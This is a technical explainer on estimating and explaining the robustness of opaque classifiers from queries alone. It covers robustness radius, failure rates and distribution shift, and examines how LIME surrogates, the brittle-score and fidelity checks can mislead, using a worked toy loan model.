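# Using black-box explanation methods to estimate and explain the robustness of an opaque machine learning model

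## What it means to explain the robustness of a model that can only be queried

Black-box explanation methods describe how a trained machine learning model behaves using only its inputs and outputs. They exist because many models are opaque. A large neural network or an ensemble of hundreds of decision trees is too complicated for anyone to read, and a company that sells predictions usually keeps its model behind an interface. Some methods fit a simple model that imitates the opaque one (LIME is the best known), some divide a prediction among the input features (Shapley values), and some look for a nearby input with a different outcome (counterfactual search). Most people use these methods to find out why a model made a particular decision, but they can also provide evidence about robustness, meaning how well a model's predictions hold up when its inputs or the population behind them change.

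An assessor with query access can choose any input, send it to the model and read the output. Some interfaces return only a label, such as "approve" or "decline". Others also return a numerical score, which is more useful because it can move towards a change of label well before the label changes. The assessor cannot see the model's internal parameters and often has no access to the training data either. The assessor wants a number for how easily the predictions change, and an account of which features or regions of the input space that number depends on. Direct testing could supply only the number, so the assessor uses explanation methods for the account.

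Any finite set of queries leaves gaps between the queried points, and the model's answers alone do not rule out unexpected behavior there.

### Terms, distances and a small example

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers compute a score and derive the label from it. When there are two labels, the label can be the sign of the score, as in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) and in the example below. The decision boundary is the set of points where the label switches.

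A surrogate is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate the opaque model's outputs near one input or across the whole dataset. An attribution assigns each feature a numerical share of one prediction. A counterfactual explanation is an input close to the original that receives a different label. Günther and colleagues separate a "strong" counterfactual, the closest such input, from a "weak" one, any input with the other label. Practical search algorithms are heuristics and guarantee only a weak counterfactual.

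Defining "close" requires a measure of distance, and three are common. Suppose a change adds 0.3 to one feature and subtracts 0.4 from another.

- The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity distance is the largest single change: 0.4.

All three require features on comparable scales. If one feature is income in dollars and another is years in the current job, a distance of 0.5 means nothing until someone rescales the features.

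Now take a toy loan model with two rescaled features, x₁ and x₂. Its score is

s(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1,

and a positive score means approve. The applicant of interest sits at (1, 1) and scores 2, a comfortable approval. The model has one defect. Inside a disc of radius 0.02 centred at (1.2, 1), the score is −0.1 and the model declines. An applicant who raises x₁ from 1 to 1.2, which ought to help, lands in the disc and loses the loan.

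Without the disc, the distance from the applicant to the boundary would be easy to compute. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives the general rule for a linear classifier: divide the size of the score by the size of the weight vector, measured in the "dual" norm, which is L2 for L2 distance, L1 for L-infinity distance and L-infinity for L1 distance. The weights here are (2, 1), so the linear boundary lies at

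- L2 distance 2/√5, about 0.89;
- L-infinity distance 2/3, about 0.67;
- L1 distance 2/2 = 1.

The disc is much closer. Its centre is 0.2 away, and the nearest point on its edge, (1.18, 1), is 0.18 away. The shortest route changes only x₁, so all three distances are 0.18. Treating the model as linear overstates the applicant's L2 margin by a factor of about five.

### Worst case: the robustness radius

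Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define the robustness radius as the shortest distance from an input to another input with a different label. Writing f(x) for the label,

ρ(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : f(x′) ≠ f(x) }.

For the loan applicant, ρ = 0.18, so no attacker can flip the decision with a smaller change. The definition of ρ uses the model's own labels rather than correct answers. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) points out that an assessor can therefore approximate ρ on unlabelled data, which suits query access well.

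Any input with a different label puts an upper bound on the radius. Finding (1.2, 1), for example, shows that ρ is at most 0.2. A lower bound is much harder to establish because it must hold for every point inside the ball, including those nobody queried. Wang and colleagues wanted to report "astuteness", the share of examples that a model classifies correctly and with a radius of at least r. They noted that nobody can measure it directly without a way to certify a lower bound, so they reported resistance to standard attacks instead.

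A radius also describes a single input. Only a classifier that gives every input the same label could have a minimum radius everywhere. The usual summary is therefore the share of realistic inputs whose radius is at least some threshold r, or Pr[ρ(x) ≥ r] for x drawn from the data distribution.

A robustness claim also depends on how distance is measured. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, counts both the norm and the radius as part of a robustness specification. Changing the norm only rescales the results for linear models, but for curved boundaries it can also change how robust points are relative to each other. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) constructs a set of points that are equally robust in L2, all at distance 1 from a parabola-shaped boundary, but whose L1 and L-infinity distances from it vary.

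### Average case: the local failure rate

The local failure rate is the probability that a random change, drawn from a stated distribution D, alters the label:

p(x) = Pr[ f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) ], with δ drawn from D.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this kind of robustness, uses the complement of the failure rate, which is the probability that the prediction does not change. For the loan applicant, let D be uniform over the square of side 1 centred on (1, 1). The linear boundary does not reach that square, so the only failures are in the disc. The disc's area is π × 0.02² ≈ 0.00126 and the square's area is 1, so the failure rate is about 0.13%, or roughly one draw in 800.

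The word "stated" in the definition carries a lot of weight. Here is the same applicant and the same model with four different squares:

| Square centred on (1, 1) | Area where the model declines | Local failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| side 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| side 0.5 | 0.00126 | 0.50% |
| side 1 | 0.00126 | 0.13% |
| side 2 | 0.25126 | 6.3% |

The smallest square misses the disc. The next two contain it, but the disc fills a smaller share of the wider one, so the wider test makes the model look better. The largest square reaches the linear boundary, where ordinary declines obscure the defect. A failure rate is therefore almost meaningless without the distribution of test inputs used to measure it.

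An assessor can estimate robustness from the model's labels alone by making random changes to an input, querying the model on each changed version, and counting the failures. *PRoA* (Zhang, 2022) also bounds a black-box network's failure probability at a chosen confidence level. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) counts an input as robust if the probability of error on randomly changed versions of it stays below a chosen level, such as 1%, and reports the share of inputs that pass.

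### Accuracy under distribution shift

Neither of the quantities defined so far covers a change in who applies for loans. To cover it, the assessor needs two sets of correctly labelled examples, one from the population the model was built for and one from the population it is now used on. The model's accuracy is acc₁ on the first set and acc₂ on the second.

The obvious thing is to compare models by acc₂. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, show why this misleads. Suppose one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second is still ahead on the new data, but it lost 14 points where the first lost 5, and its lead owes more to general accuracy than to robustness. Their remedy is "effective robustness":

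acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where β(a) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with standard accuracy a typically reach, estimated by fitting a curve to many of them. A positive value means the model holds up better than its standard accuracy predicts. This is awkward for someone with query access to a single model, because β has to come from other models tested on the same two datasets.

The toy loan model has no population and no correct labels, so it has no true value here. But suppose the linear rule is correct everywhere. The model is then right on 99.87% of applicants spread evenly over the square of side 1. If a new product brings in applicants who are all within 0.02 of (1.2, 1), the model's accuracy on them is zero.

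### How far the three can diverge

If the robustness radius is larger than every change that D can produce, the local failure rate is zero. The converse is false. Robey and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 8/255. A network trained with their own method had 93.77% accuracy when the changes were random, but 0.71% when an attack algorithm chose them.

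Zhang and colleagues report the same pattern, and their results also show what happens to a network after adversarial training, in which the training data include worst-case changes. Both networks below share one architecture (ResNet-18) and the CIFAR-10 data:

| | Standard training | Adversarial training (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged images | 94.85% | 83.83% |
| Labels kept, uniform noise up to 0.03 | 97.64% | 99.63% |
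| Labels kept, uniform noise up to 0.12 | 47.07% | 94.85% |
| Accuracy under the strongest attack | 0.0% | 46.34% |

The noise rows cover only images that the network originally classified correctly, while the attack row covers the whole test set. Even allowing for this difference, the first column shows that the standard network performs poorly under the attack. An assessor who tested it only with small random noise would have correctly reported a figure close to 98% for that noise, but would have missed the network's weakness to the attack.

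Much of the gap is due to geometry. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that when the boundary is nearly flat, the distance to it along a random direction is on the order of √d times the shortest distance, where d is the number of input features. This is because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost at right angles to the shortest path to the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the factor is around 55. The loan model has only two features, which give a factor of about 1.4, and its failure rate is low because the disc is tiny. The distinction matters for explanation because scores at nearby points can reveal the direction of a flat boundary that is close, whereas the scores around (1, 1) contain no trace of the disc until a query lands in it.

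Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker restricted to a random subset of directions. An attacker who can use 1% of the dimensions needs a change only about ten times the minimum. So a near-zero failure rate under pure noise is poor reassurance if whoever supplies the inputs has even limited control over them.

Distribution shift differs from the other two in a less predictable way. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested twenty adversarially trained image networks on pictures with swapped backgrounds. When the new backgrounds came from random other classes instead of the same class, the relative drop in accuracy was 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 18.9% for an adversarially trained one. Their explanation is that an attacker with a fixed L1 or L2 budget must spread it over more features when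 a model also uses the background, so training against such attackers encourages reliance on backgrounds. The harm appeared only where the shift broke the link between object and background. Under blur and noise, which degrade both alike, the adversarially trained networks did about as well as their standard accuracy would suggest.

This tendency can reverse. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found that training on data perturbed with L-infinity changes reduced reliance on a background feature when that feature was moderately misleading. Their evidence comes from a theoretical analysis of linear classifiers and experiments on synthetic data, so it is unclear how often real models meet these conditions.

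The broadest evidence comes from Taori and colleagues, who evaluated 204 image models in 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to artificial changes, including noise and adversarial attacks, at best weakly predicted robustness to naturally occurring shifts. The models all classify photographs and date from 2020 or earlier, so the study would need to be repeated on loan data before anyone relied on it heavily. Still, it would be rash to promise how a model will perform on next year's applicants based only on a measured radius and failure rate.

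### Stability of the explanation is something else

A large part of the literature on explanation methods uses the word "robustness" for a property of the explanation. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) is an influential case. Writing E(x) for the attribution at x, it measures the largest value of

‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

over inputs x′ near x. A large value means that a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. In one of its tests, an image network assigned a photograph of a dog the class "bull mastiff" with probability 0.7308. A version with changes almost invisible to the eye got the same class with probability 0.7307. The prediction had hardly moved, and the two explanations looked nothing alike.

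This usage is still current. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) defines a "robustness score" by adding Gaussian noise to an input, recomputing the attribution and averaging how much it changes, with 1 meaning no change. The formula does not include the model's label, so an explainer that returned the same list of numbers for every input would get a perfect score on any model. A reader who sees "robustness: 0.98" in an audit report that uses this score could easily think it describes the model's decisions. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods for explanations, adopts the term "continuity" to reduce this confusion.

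Measurements on real models support treating the robustness of predictions and the stability of explanations as separate properties. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) compares types of security classifier, including random forests and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. On a phishing dataset, XGBoost's predictions were about as robust as the random forest's or more so, but its attributions drifted more. Changes too weak to flip its labels still altered its explanations substantially. Each stability score comes from a single run, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

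Explanation stability also depends on the explanation method, not just the model. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared three highly accurate chest X-ray networks using attribution methods that included LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. InceptionV3 was the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 ranked ahead under Grad-CAM++, which lowered InceptionV3's score by 17.3%. The ranking changed because of the method, since the networks were the same.

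An unstable explanation can be correct, because if the model's behaviour changes between two neighbouring inputs, an accurate explanation has to change too. For example, a model with score 10 + sin(1000x₁) never scores below 9, so its label never changes and its robustness radius is infinite. But its slope, which many attribution methods use, swings between −1000 and 1000 over tiny distances, so an explanation based on that slope will look very unstable.

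The loan model is the opposite case. Its slope is exactly (2, 1) everywhere outside the disc, so slope-based attributions are identical for the applicant at (1, 1) and every neighbour within 0.18. With noise of standard deviation 0.03, the disc's nearest edge is six standard deviations away, so the 2026 auditing framework's robustness score would be 1 in any run of realistic length, even though the model declines applicants 0.18 away.

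## Estimating robustness from a local linear surrogate

An assessor who knew the loan model's weights, 2 and 1, could compute the distance to its linear boundary with one division. An opaque model's weights are unavailable, but the assessor can fit a linear model to its outputs near one input and use that model's weights instead. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits such a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain single predictions. They did not propose it as a measure of robustness, and it needs substantial changes before it can serve as one.

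### How LIME fits its surrogate

To explain the model f at an input x, LIME goes through these steps:

1. Describe x by a list of on/off features that a person can read, such as "this word is present" or "this patch of the image is visible".
2. Make N altered copies of x by switching off random subsets of those features.
3. Turn each copy back into a real input z, query the model and record f(z). For a classifier, f(z) is usually the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately.
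4. Give each copy a weight for its closeness to x, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model g by minimising Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is the on/off description of z, while allowing at most K non-zero weights in g.

Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select them with the Lasso, a form of regression that sets small weights to exactly zero. They then refit the weights of those K features by ordinary least squares. With N = 5,000, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop.

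The limit of K features keeps the explanation short, but it is a bad idea when estimating robustness. A dropped feature has a weight of zero, so changing it has no effect in the surrogate. An attacker who shifts thousands of pixels by a tiny amount is using the features that the Lasso drops. Anyone using the surrogate to estimate a distance should therefore switch feature selection off.

LIME is better at finding which features a model relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words per review, so the words each classifier relied on were known, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. They also trained a deliberately bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background. Of 27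 graduate students who saw ten of its predictions, 10 trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw the LIME explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Finding that a model relies on snow is useful evidence about distribution shift, because the model will probably fail on wolves photographed in summer. The example is easy, though, because it has one planted flaw that anyone can recognise in a picture. The explanation also does not measure how far an input must move before its label changes.

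### Why the weights are usually not slopes

Computing such a number requires the slope for each input, which is the change in score per unit change in that input. The standard LIME software returns something else, which depends on the kind of data.

**Tables.** Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked through the default code in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The software cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a reference dataset. For each of 5,000 samples it picks a bin at random for every feature and draws a value inside that bin. The surrogate never sees the value. It sees only a 1 if the value fell in the same bin as the original input's, and a 0 otherwise. (The default kernel width grows with the number of features d: Garreau and von Luxburg write it as √(0.75d), while *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) has 0.75√d.)

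For a linear model with coefficient λ on some feature, they proved that with many samples the LIME weight comes out as

λ × (mean value in the input's own bin − average of the mean values in the other bins).

Each LIME weight is the model's coefficient multiplied by a second factor that has nothing to do with the model. In the loan model without the disc, suppose past applicants were spread evenly from 0 to 2.1 on both features. The applicant at (1, 1) falls in the second of four bins, which is lower than average, so the second factor is −0.35 and the LIME weights are −0.70 and −0.35. Both weights are negative even though raising either feature raises the score. With five bins, the applicant falls in the middle bin and both weights are zero. Dividing the score of 2 by the L2 norm of the weights gives 2.56 with four bins and infinity with five, whereas the distance to the linear boundary is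 0.89.

The collapse to zero also happens outside the toy example. In Garreau and von Luxburg's linear model of ten features, going from four bins to five sent every weight to nearly zero. They also showed that any two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, so an input next to the boundary can get the same explanation as one far from it. They had already warned in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that binning loses "the obvious link with the gradient".

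For text, LIME deletes random words, removing every occurrence of each. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) found in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that, for a linear model, a word's weight is roughly its coefficient multiplied by its TF-IDF value, which is higher for words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. This product is the effect of deleting the word, and it doesn't measure how the prediction would change if someone misspelled the word or replaced it with a synonym. The weight also depends on the kernel width. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative weight at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2, and they knew of no principled way to choose the width.

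A photograph has too many pixels for an explanation to list each one, so LIME first divides it into super-pixels, which are patches of similar colour. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default procedure. LIME switches each patch on or off at random, with equal probability, and fills each switched-off patch with its own average colour. It makes 1,000 such images and regresses the model's outputs on the on/off switches. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, a 2026 study of scanned pages, still describes image LIME this way, with the regression "performed on" the switches and not on the image itself.

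For a linear model, the weight of a patch is the sum over its pixels of

coefficient × (pixel value − replacement value).

Suppose a model's score is the total brightness of one patch, so every pixel in the patch has the same coefficient. Replacing the patch with its average colour does not change the total, so LIME gives the patch a weight of zero, even though it is the only part of the image that affects the score. An attacker who brightens every pixel in the patch by a small amount changes the score by that amount times the coefficient times the number of pixels.

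The altered images are also far from the original. The coin flips switch off half of the patches on average, and with the default kernel width of 0.25, an image with half its patches switched off still has a weight of about 0.50, compared with 1 for the untouched image. By contrast, the attacks in the previous section changed each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range.

Image LIME's weights still carry some information about the model's slopes. Garreau and Mardaoui found that for smooth models the weights resemble integrated gradients, a method that averages the slopes along a straight path from the image to its replacement. They compared the top five patches under each method by dividing the number of shared patches by the number of distinct ones. This overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image network, against about 0.05 for random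 choices. However, the weights average the slopes over a path that runs far outside any small ball around the image.

### From a surrogate to a distance

The remedy is to sample points and fit the surrogate in the model's own input space. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, discuss a variant of LIME called C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the real-valued features and fits a linear model to the noisy inputs. Its weights approximate the model's slope averaged over the noise. Han and colleagues argue that the original LIME, which substitutes on/off inputs for continuous ones, is "not true function approximation".

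Suppose, then, that the assessor has a surrogate g(x) = w·x + b in the original inputs, and that the label is the sign of g. A change δ moves the surrogate's score by w·δ, so reaching the boundary from x₀ requires

w·δ = −g(x₀).

Hölder's inequality limits how much a change of a given size can achieve:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. Putting the two lines together, any change that reaches the boundary must satisfy ‖δ‖_p ≥ |g(x₀)| / ‖w‖_q. Some change always achieves equality, so the surrogate's distance to its boundary follows the rule already applied to the loan model:

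r_p(x₀) = |g(x₀)| / ‖w‖_q.

The change that achieves it depends on the norm. In L2 it runs straight along w. In L-infinity it moves every feature by the same amount, each in its harmful direction. In L1 it spends everything on the feature with the largest weight. For the loan applicant, with g(x₀) = 2 and w = (2, 1):

| Distance | Dual norm of w | Cheapest change | Estimate | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
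| L2 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (−0.80, −0.40) | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| L-infinity | 3 | (−0.67, −0.67) | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| L1 | 2 | (−1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.18 |

If f is a probability and the label changes at 0.5, the numerator becomes |g(x₀) − 0.5|. With more than two classes, the assessor fits a surrogate for each class and subtracts each other class's surrogate from the predicted class's. The assessor then applies the formula to each difference and keeps the smallest result.

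The estimates in the table assume that none of the samples used for the fit land in the disc. A few samples landing there raise the estimates further above 0.18, which makes the applicant look safer even though the disc is what puts the applicant at risk. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, about 0.27% of samples land in the disc, and the model scores them −0.1 where the linear rule would have given about 2.4. These low scores lie on the side where x₁ is high, so they flatten the fitted slope. With a very large sample, the weight on x₁ settles near 1.86 instead of 2 while the surrogate's score at the applicant barely changes, so the estimates rise to 0.94 in L2 and 0.70 in L-infinity.

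This happens because least squares averages over the neighbourhood, while the robustness radius depends on the worst point in it. The CLEVER score instead uses an estimate of the steepest nearby slope. The surrogate's distance is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the radius, but one extra query can turn it into an upper bound. The L2 estimate puts the boundary at (0.2, 0.6), and a query just beyond that point returns "decline", so the radius is at most about 0.89.

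The estimate is even less reliable when the interface returns only labels. If every sampled point gets the label "approve", the fitted weights are zero and the estimate is infinite. Even with scores, the estimate depends on where the assessor samples. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) found that a coefficient changed sign when they widened the sampling radius around one input.

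### The brittle-score

Vora and Samala (2022) made an early attempt to score robustness from explanations in *Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness*, which they presented at a workshop of the ICML machine learning conference. They reasoned that a robust model's output should change little when its input changes a little, so its gradient should be small, and that LIME weights can stand in for a gradient nobody can observe. For n unlabelled inputs with d features each, they define

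brittle-score = (1/nd) Σᵢ ‖LIME(xᵢ)‖₁,

which is the average absolute LIME weight. Their hypothesis is that one model is more robust than another exactly when its brittle-score is lower. The score requires no correct labels and no search for adversarial examples, which would be very convenient if it worked. The L1 norm is also a sensible choice for L-infinity attacks, since it is the dual norm in the formula above.

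Their controlled experiment used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained three architectures (a two-layer fully connected network and convolutional networks with three and five layers) twice each, once normally and once adversarially with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. On 1,000 validation images, the adversarially trained version of each architecture had the lower brittle-score. They also judged the adversarially trained networks' explanations "sharper", with larger areas of zero weight.

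They then scored fifteen networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that reports each network's accuracy under a standard set of attacks. They used 3,000 images each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs sorted into 100 classes) and 100 for ImageNet, a much larger collection. Each LIME fit used 1,000 samples.

| Dataset | Accuracy under attack (%) | Brittle-score | Fall from the standard network |
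|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 (standard) | 0.6028 | |
| | 41.44 | 0.5984 | 0.7% |
| | 49.25 | 0.5962 | 1.1% |
| | 56.17 | 0.5960 | 1.1% |
| | 60.27 | 0.5960 | 1.1% |
| | 66.56 | 0.5956 | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.95 (standard) | 0.6073 | |
| | 18.95 | 0.6012 | 1.0% |
| | 28.5 | 0.5992 | 1.3% |
| | 30.03 | 0.5984 | 1.5% |
| | 36.88 | 0.5977 | 1.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.0 (standard) | 0.74341 | |
| | 26.24 | 0.74314 | 0.036% |
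| | 29.22 | 0.74312 | 0.039% |
| | 38.14 | 0.74309 | 0.043% |

On all three datasets, the score falls every time robust accuracy rises, apart from one tie. Randomly shuffled scores would match the ordering this well only about once in a million tries. The choice of networks could weaken this evidence, because RobustBench lists many more and Vora and Samala give no rule for choosing these fifteen. But it would take a lot of selection to produce this pattern by chance, so the score probably reflects some real difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

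The score changes little even when robust accuracy changes a lot. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rises from 0 to 66.56% while the score falls from 0.6028 to 0.5956. More than half of that drop is between the standard network and the least robust defended network. The defended networks' scores therefore differ very little, and two of these networks have the same score although their robust accuracy differs by four percentage points.

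On ImageNet the whole range is 0.00032, and the paper gives no error bars. With 100 images, the standard error of a difference between two networks is a tenth of its standard deviation across images. The gap of 0.00002 between the networks at 26.24% and 29.22% would reach two standard errors only if that standard deviation were 0.0001 or less. LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same network and image differ. The noise may be that small, but this needs to be shown, and repeating the runs with new random seeds would have been enough.

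A deeper problem is that the score leaves out the margin. The distance formula divides |g(x₀)| by the size of the weights, and the brittle-score keeps only the size of the weights. Two versions of the loan model show what goes wrong:

- Halve every score, so that s(x) becomes x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5 outside the disc. Every decision stays the same, and so does every applicant's robustness radius. But the weights halve, so a brittle-score computed from them falls from 1.5 to 0.75.
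- Keep the original scores and compare the applicant at (1, 1) with one at (0.1, 0.85), who scores 0.05. The weights are (2, 1) for both, so both contribute equally to the brittle-score. Their L2 distances to the linear boundary are 0.89 and 0.02.

The halved model suggests that the results in the table may simply reflect lower confidence. Adversarial training often makes a network less confident, and less confident outputs give smaller LIME weights whether or not the boundary has moved. Vora and Samala did not test for this, but they could have computed |g(x₀)| / ‖w‖₁ for each image and checked whether it orders the networks better than the weights alone. Both numbers come from the fitted surrogate, so the check requires no further queries.

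It is also unclear what their LIME weights measured. For the sampling step they cite the original LIME paper, which greys out super-pixels in images. If they did the same, the score reflects how networks respond to losing large parts of a picture, and the claim that LIME approximates the gradient fails for the reasons given earlier. If they perturbed individual pixels, 1,000 samples are too few to determine the 3,072 weights that a CIFAR-10 image requires, so the result would not be the gradient either.

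The scores of 0.60 and 0.74 are also puzzlingly large. When a model's output is a probability and fair coin flips switch the patches, the squared LIME weights sum to at most about 1. The average absolute weight over 60 patches, a typical number in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments, therefore cannot exceed about 0.13, which is far below both scores. Perhaps the networks returned raw scores instead of probabilities, or perhaps d counts something other than patches. Anyone trying to reproduce the table would have to settle this first.

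Nobody seems to have published a replication, or a later version of the score that restores the margin. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) instead uses LIME to find features to which an image network is overly sensitive, then suppresses them through masking, penalties on large gradients and adversarial training. It reports better adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without loss of ordinary accuracy. This is some evidence that LIME weights locate fragile features, although adversarial training would help by itself. The method also requires control over training, which an assessor with query access does not have.

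Other researchers have tried to improve the surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists fifteen LIME-style methods, ten of which keep some form of linear surrogate. The paper's own method uses a small neural network built from a decision tree instead. This network follows curved boundaries more closely, but the one-line distance formula no longer applies.

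*ABLE* (2025) looks more promising for measuring distance to the boundary. It adds bounded noise to the input, runs an adversarial attack from each noisy point, and fits a local linear model to pairs of points that bracket the boundary. This model describes the part of the boundary that the attacks reached, whereas LIME extrapolates to the boundary from scores around the input. However, the assessor has to run attacks, which the brittle-score was meant to avoid.

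## Checking where a surrogate can be trusted

The distance formula assumes that the surrogate's weights accurately describe the model. Before using it, an assessor should measure the surrogate's error on fresh samples and at several distances from the input, check that the samples are inputs the model could really receive, and repeat the fit with new random seeds. These checks take little work and catch many bad surrogates, but they can still miss a small defect such as the disc in the loan model. A guarantee about the label requires a limit on the surrogate's largest error anywhere in the region.

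### Error on fresh samples

Two measures of fidelity are common. The root-mean-square error is the typical gap between the model's score f and the surrogate's score g. The other, R², compares the surrogate with a constant guess:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(z) − g(z))² / Σ(f(z) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the model's average score over the samples z. A perfect surrogate has R² = 1, and one that does no better than the constant has R² = 0.

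The assessor should compute both measures on samples that were not used to fit the surrogate. Han and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations skip this step, so a surrogate can overfit to a small number of samples. If there are fewer samples than weights, a surrogate fitted by least squares can match every sample exactly and still be wrong on other inputs.

We can fit a linear surrogate to the loan model using a very large number of samples spread evenly over the square of side 1 around the applicant. Its weights are 1.99 and 1.00, and its score at the applicant is 2.00. Inside the disc, it predicts about 2.4 where the model returns −0.1, so its largest error is about 2.5. Most people would still accept the fit, because it explains about 98% of the variance with a root-mean-square error of 0.09. A test on 1,000 fresh samples has a 28% chance of missing the disc altogether,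 and would then measure almost no error.

Fidelity is still a much better check than scores computed from the explanation alone. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, rebuilt each model's predictions by adding up the feature effects in its explanation, then measured how well the result matched the model on unseen data. They also deliberately damaged explanations to test which quality metrics would detect it. Complexity and sparseness, which measure how concentrated the attributions are, gave better scores to the damaged explanations than to the intact ones.

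### Error at several distances

An overall score can hide a poor fit close to the input. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network on a two-feature dataset shaped like interlocking half-moons, and picked 50 points where its predicted probability was between 0.49 and 0.51. Around each one he fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 Gaussian samples and tested it on 4,500 new ones:

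| Distance from the input | Share of test samples | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| all distances | 100% | 0.0536 |

The error near the input is twice the overall error because most of the samples are far from the input, where the surrogate is more accurate. At the 50 points themselves, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. These points lie on the decision boundary, where an error of that size easily changes the label.

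A decomposition in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) shows how large the error in one part of the neighbourhood can be for a given overall error. If that part holds a share P of the samples, its mean squared error is at most the overall mean squared error divided by P. For Burger's inner region, this limit is 0.0536 / 0.043, or about 1.25. A squared difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so the overall score put no limit on the error near the input. In the loan model, the disc holds 0.126% of the samples and the overall squared error is 0.0078, so the root-mean-square error inside the disc can be at most about 2.5, which is also its actual value.

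### The sampling region decides which boundary the surrogate describes

*Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (Laugel, Renard and colleagues, 2018) tests how sampling across the whole dataset affects LIME's explanations of a random forest trained on half-moons. LIME was used to explain three predictions in different parts of the data, where the forest's decision boundary ran in visibly different directions. The three linear boundaries LIME produced had similar slopes. They followed the overall shape of the forest's boundary, and features that mattered only locally had little influence on them.

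Narrowing the kernel helped only a little. Laugel and colleagues therefore moved the samples. They searched in growing spheres around the input until they found a point with a different label, then drew training samples evenly from a sphere around that point. To compare methods they used "local fidelity", which is the surrogate's accuracy at reproducing the model's labels inside a ball around the input. On four public datasets, with a ball radius of 5% of the largest distance from the input to any data point, the average scores were as follows (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance):

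| Dataset | LIME | LIME, tuned kernel width | Samples around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

This score suits robustness work because it measures whether the surrogate places the boundary correctly. But it requires the ball to contain points with both labels, so it is of little use for an input far from any boundary.

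The nearest stretch of boundary also determines the robustness radius. For the loan applicant, a search in growing spheres has a good chance of finding the disc, because the disc fills one-fortieth of the ring between distances 0.18 and 0.22. The linear surrogate fitted next would be much less useful to the assessor than the single point that the search found. Only 0.4% of the points in a sphere of radius 0.3 around the disc's edge are declined, so the fitted surface is almost flat.

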